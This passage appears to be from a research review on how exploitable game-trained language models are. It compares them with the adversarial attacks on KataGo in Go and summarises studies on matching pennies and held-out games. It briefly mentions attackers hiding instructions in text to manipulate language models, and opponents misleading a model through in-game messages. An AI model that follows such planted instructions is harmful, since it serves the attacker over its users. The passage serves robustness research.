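Nobody appears to have published an adversarial policy against a game-trained language model, though such work would be easy to miss in a field growing this quickly. The attackers in GPT-Red trained against language models, but they hid instructions in text instead of playing a game.

The closest match is a simple case in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026). Six general-purpose models played a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, in which a predictable player loses money. The paper used half of each model's replies to choose the best response and the other half to measure what that response earned. Opponents fitted this way earned between 15.9% and 56.2% more than at equilibrium. When the models could use a tool that generates random choices, the extra earnings fell to between −1.5% and 13.7%, and for two of the six they were within sampling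 error of zero, so much of the weakness was an inability to act randomly without help. These models had not trained on the game, so the result does not show whether such training would remove the weakness or create new ones.

The studies that included opponents tested quite different things:

| Study | What changed as the agent learned | New games | New opponents | Opponent fitted to beat the finished model |
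|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Weights | Three larger games | Search programs, equilibrium policies | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Snake, Pig Dice, Truth and Deception | Gemini 2.0 Flash, models trained on other games | No |
| Li and colleagues | Weights | 54 new versions of games | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a rival trained model | No |
| Schipper and colleagues | Notes and prompts | None | Scripted teams | No |
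| *Do Language Models Mix?* | Nothing | None | One fitted to each model | Yes |

The held-out games usually came with a different opponent as well, so a poor result in Connect Four could mean that the model did not understand the game or that it could not handle a search program as an opponent.

A high win rate against opponents the tester chose does not limit how badly a fixed policy can do against an opponent trained to beat it. This lesson from Go also applies to language models because it does not depend on the type of agent. Language models may also share part of the cause of the Go agents' failures. In SPIRAL, as in KataGo, one network plays both sides, so an error of judgement that both sides share can go unpunished in self-play.

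The details of the Go attacks do not carry over to language models. KataGo's trouble with rings comes from a particular way of judging connected stones, and nothing suggests that a language model would have a similar blind spot in poker or negotiation. The Go attacks used around a tenth of KataGo's training compute, but this doesn't tell us how much compute an attack on a language model would need. Broad knowledge might protect a model, since people who understand the idea of a surrounded group can defend against many variants of the ring attack. It might also give an attacker more to exploit. In games where players can write to each other, an opponent could try to mislead the model through messages as well as moves.

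The game-trained models in these studies are also much weaker at their games than KataGo is at Go. The GameSmith model lost most of its series to another small language model, and *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that even leading models were unreliable in simple two-player games. A moderately good opponent could beat such players, so to show an exploit like the one in Go, an attacker would have to beat the model and also lose to an ordinary player that the model beats.

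In the smallest games used in training, researchers could measure how exploitable a model is without training an attacker. Kuhn poker, for example, has only 12 situations in which a player makes a decision. Researchers could present each one to a frozen model a few hundred times, estimate how often it chooses each action, and calculate the exact best response to those estimates. The model's score against an equilibrium policy cannot measure its exploitability.
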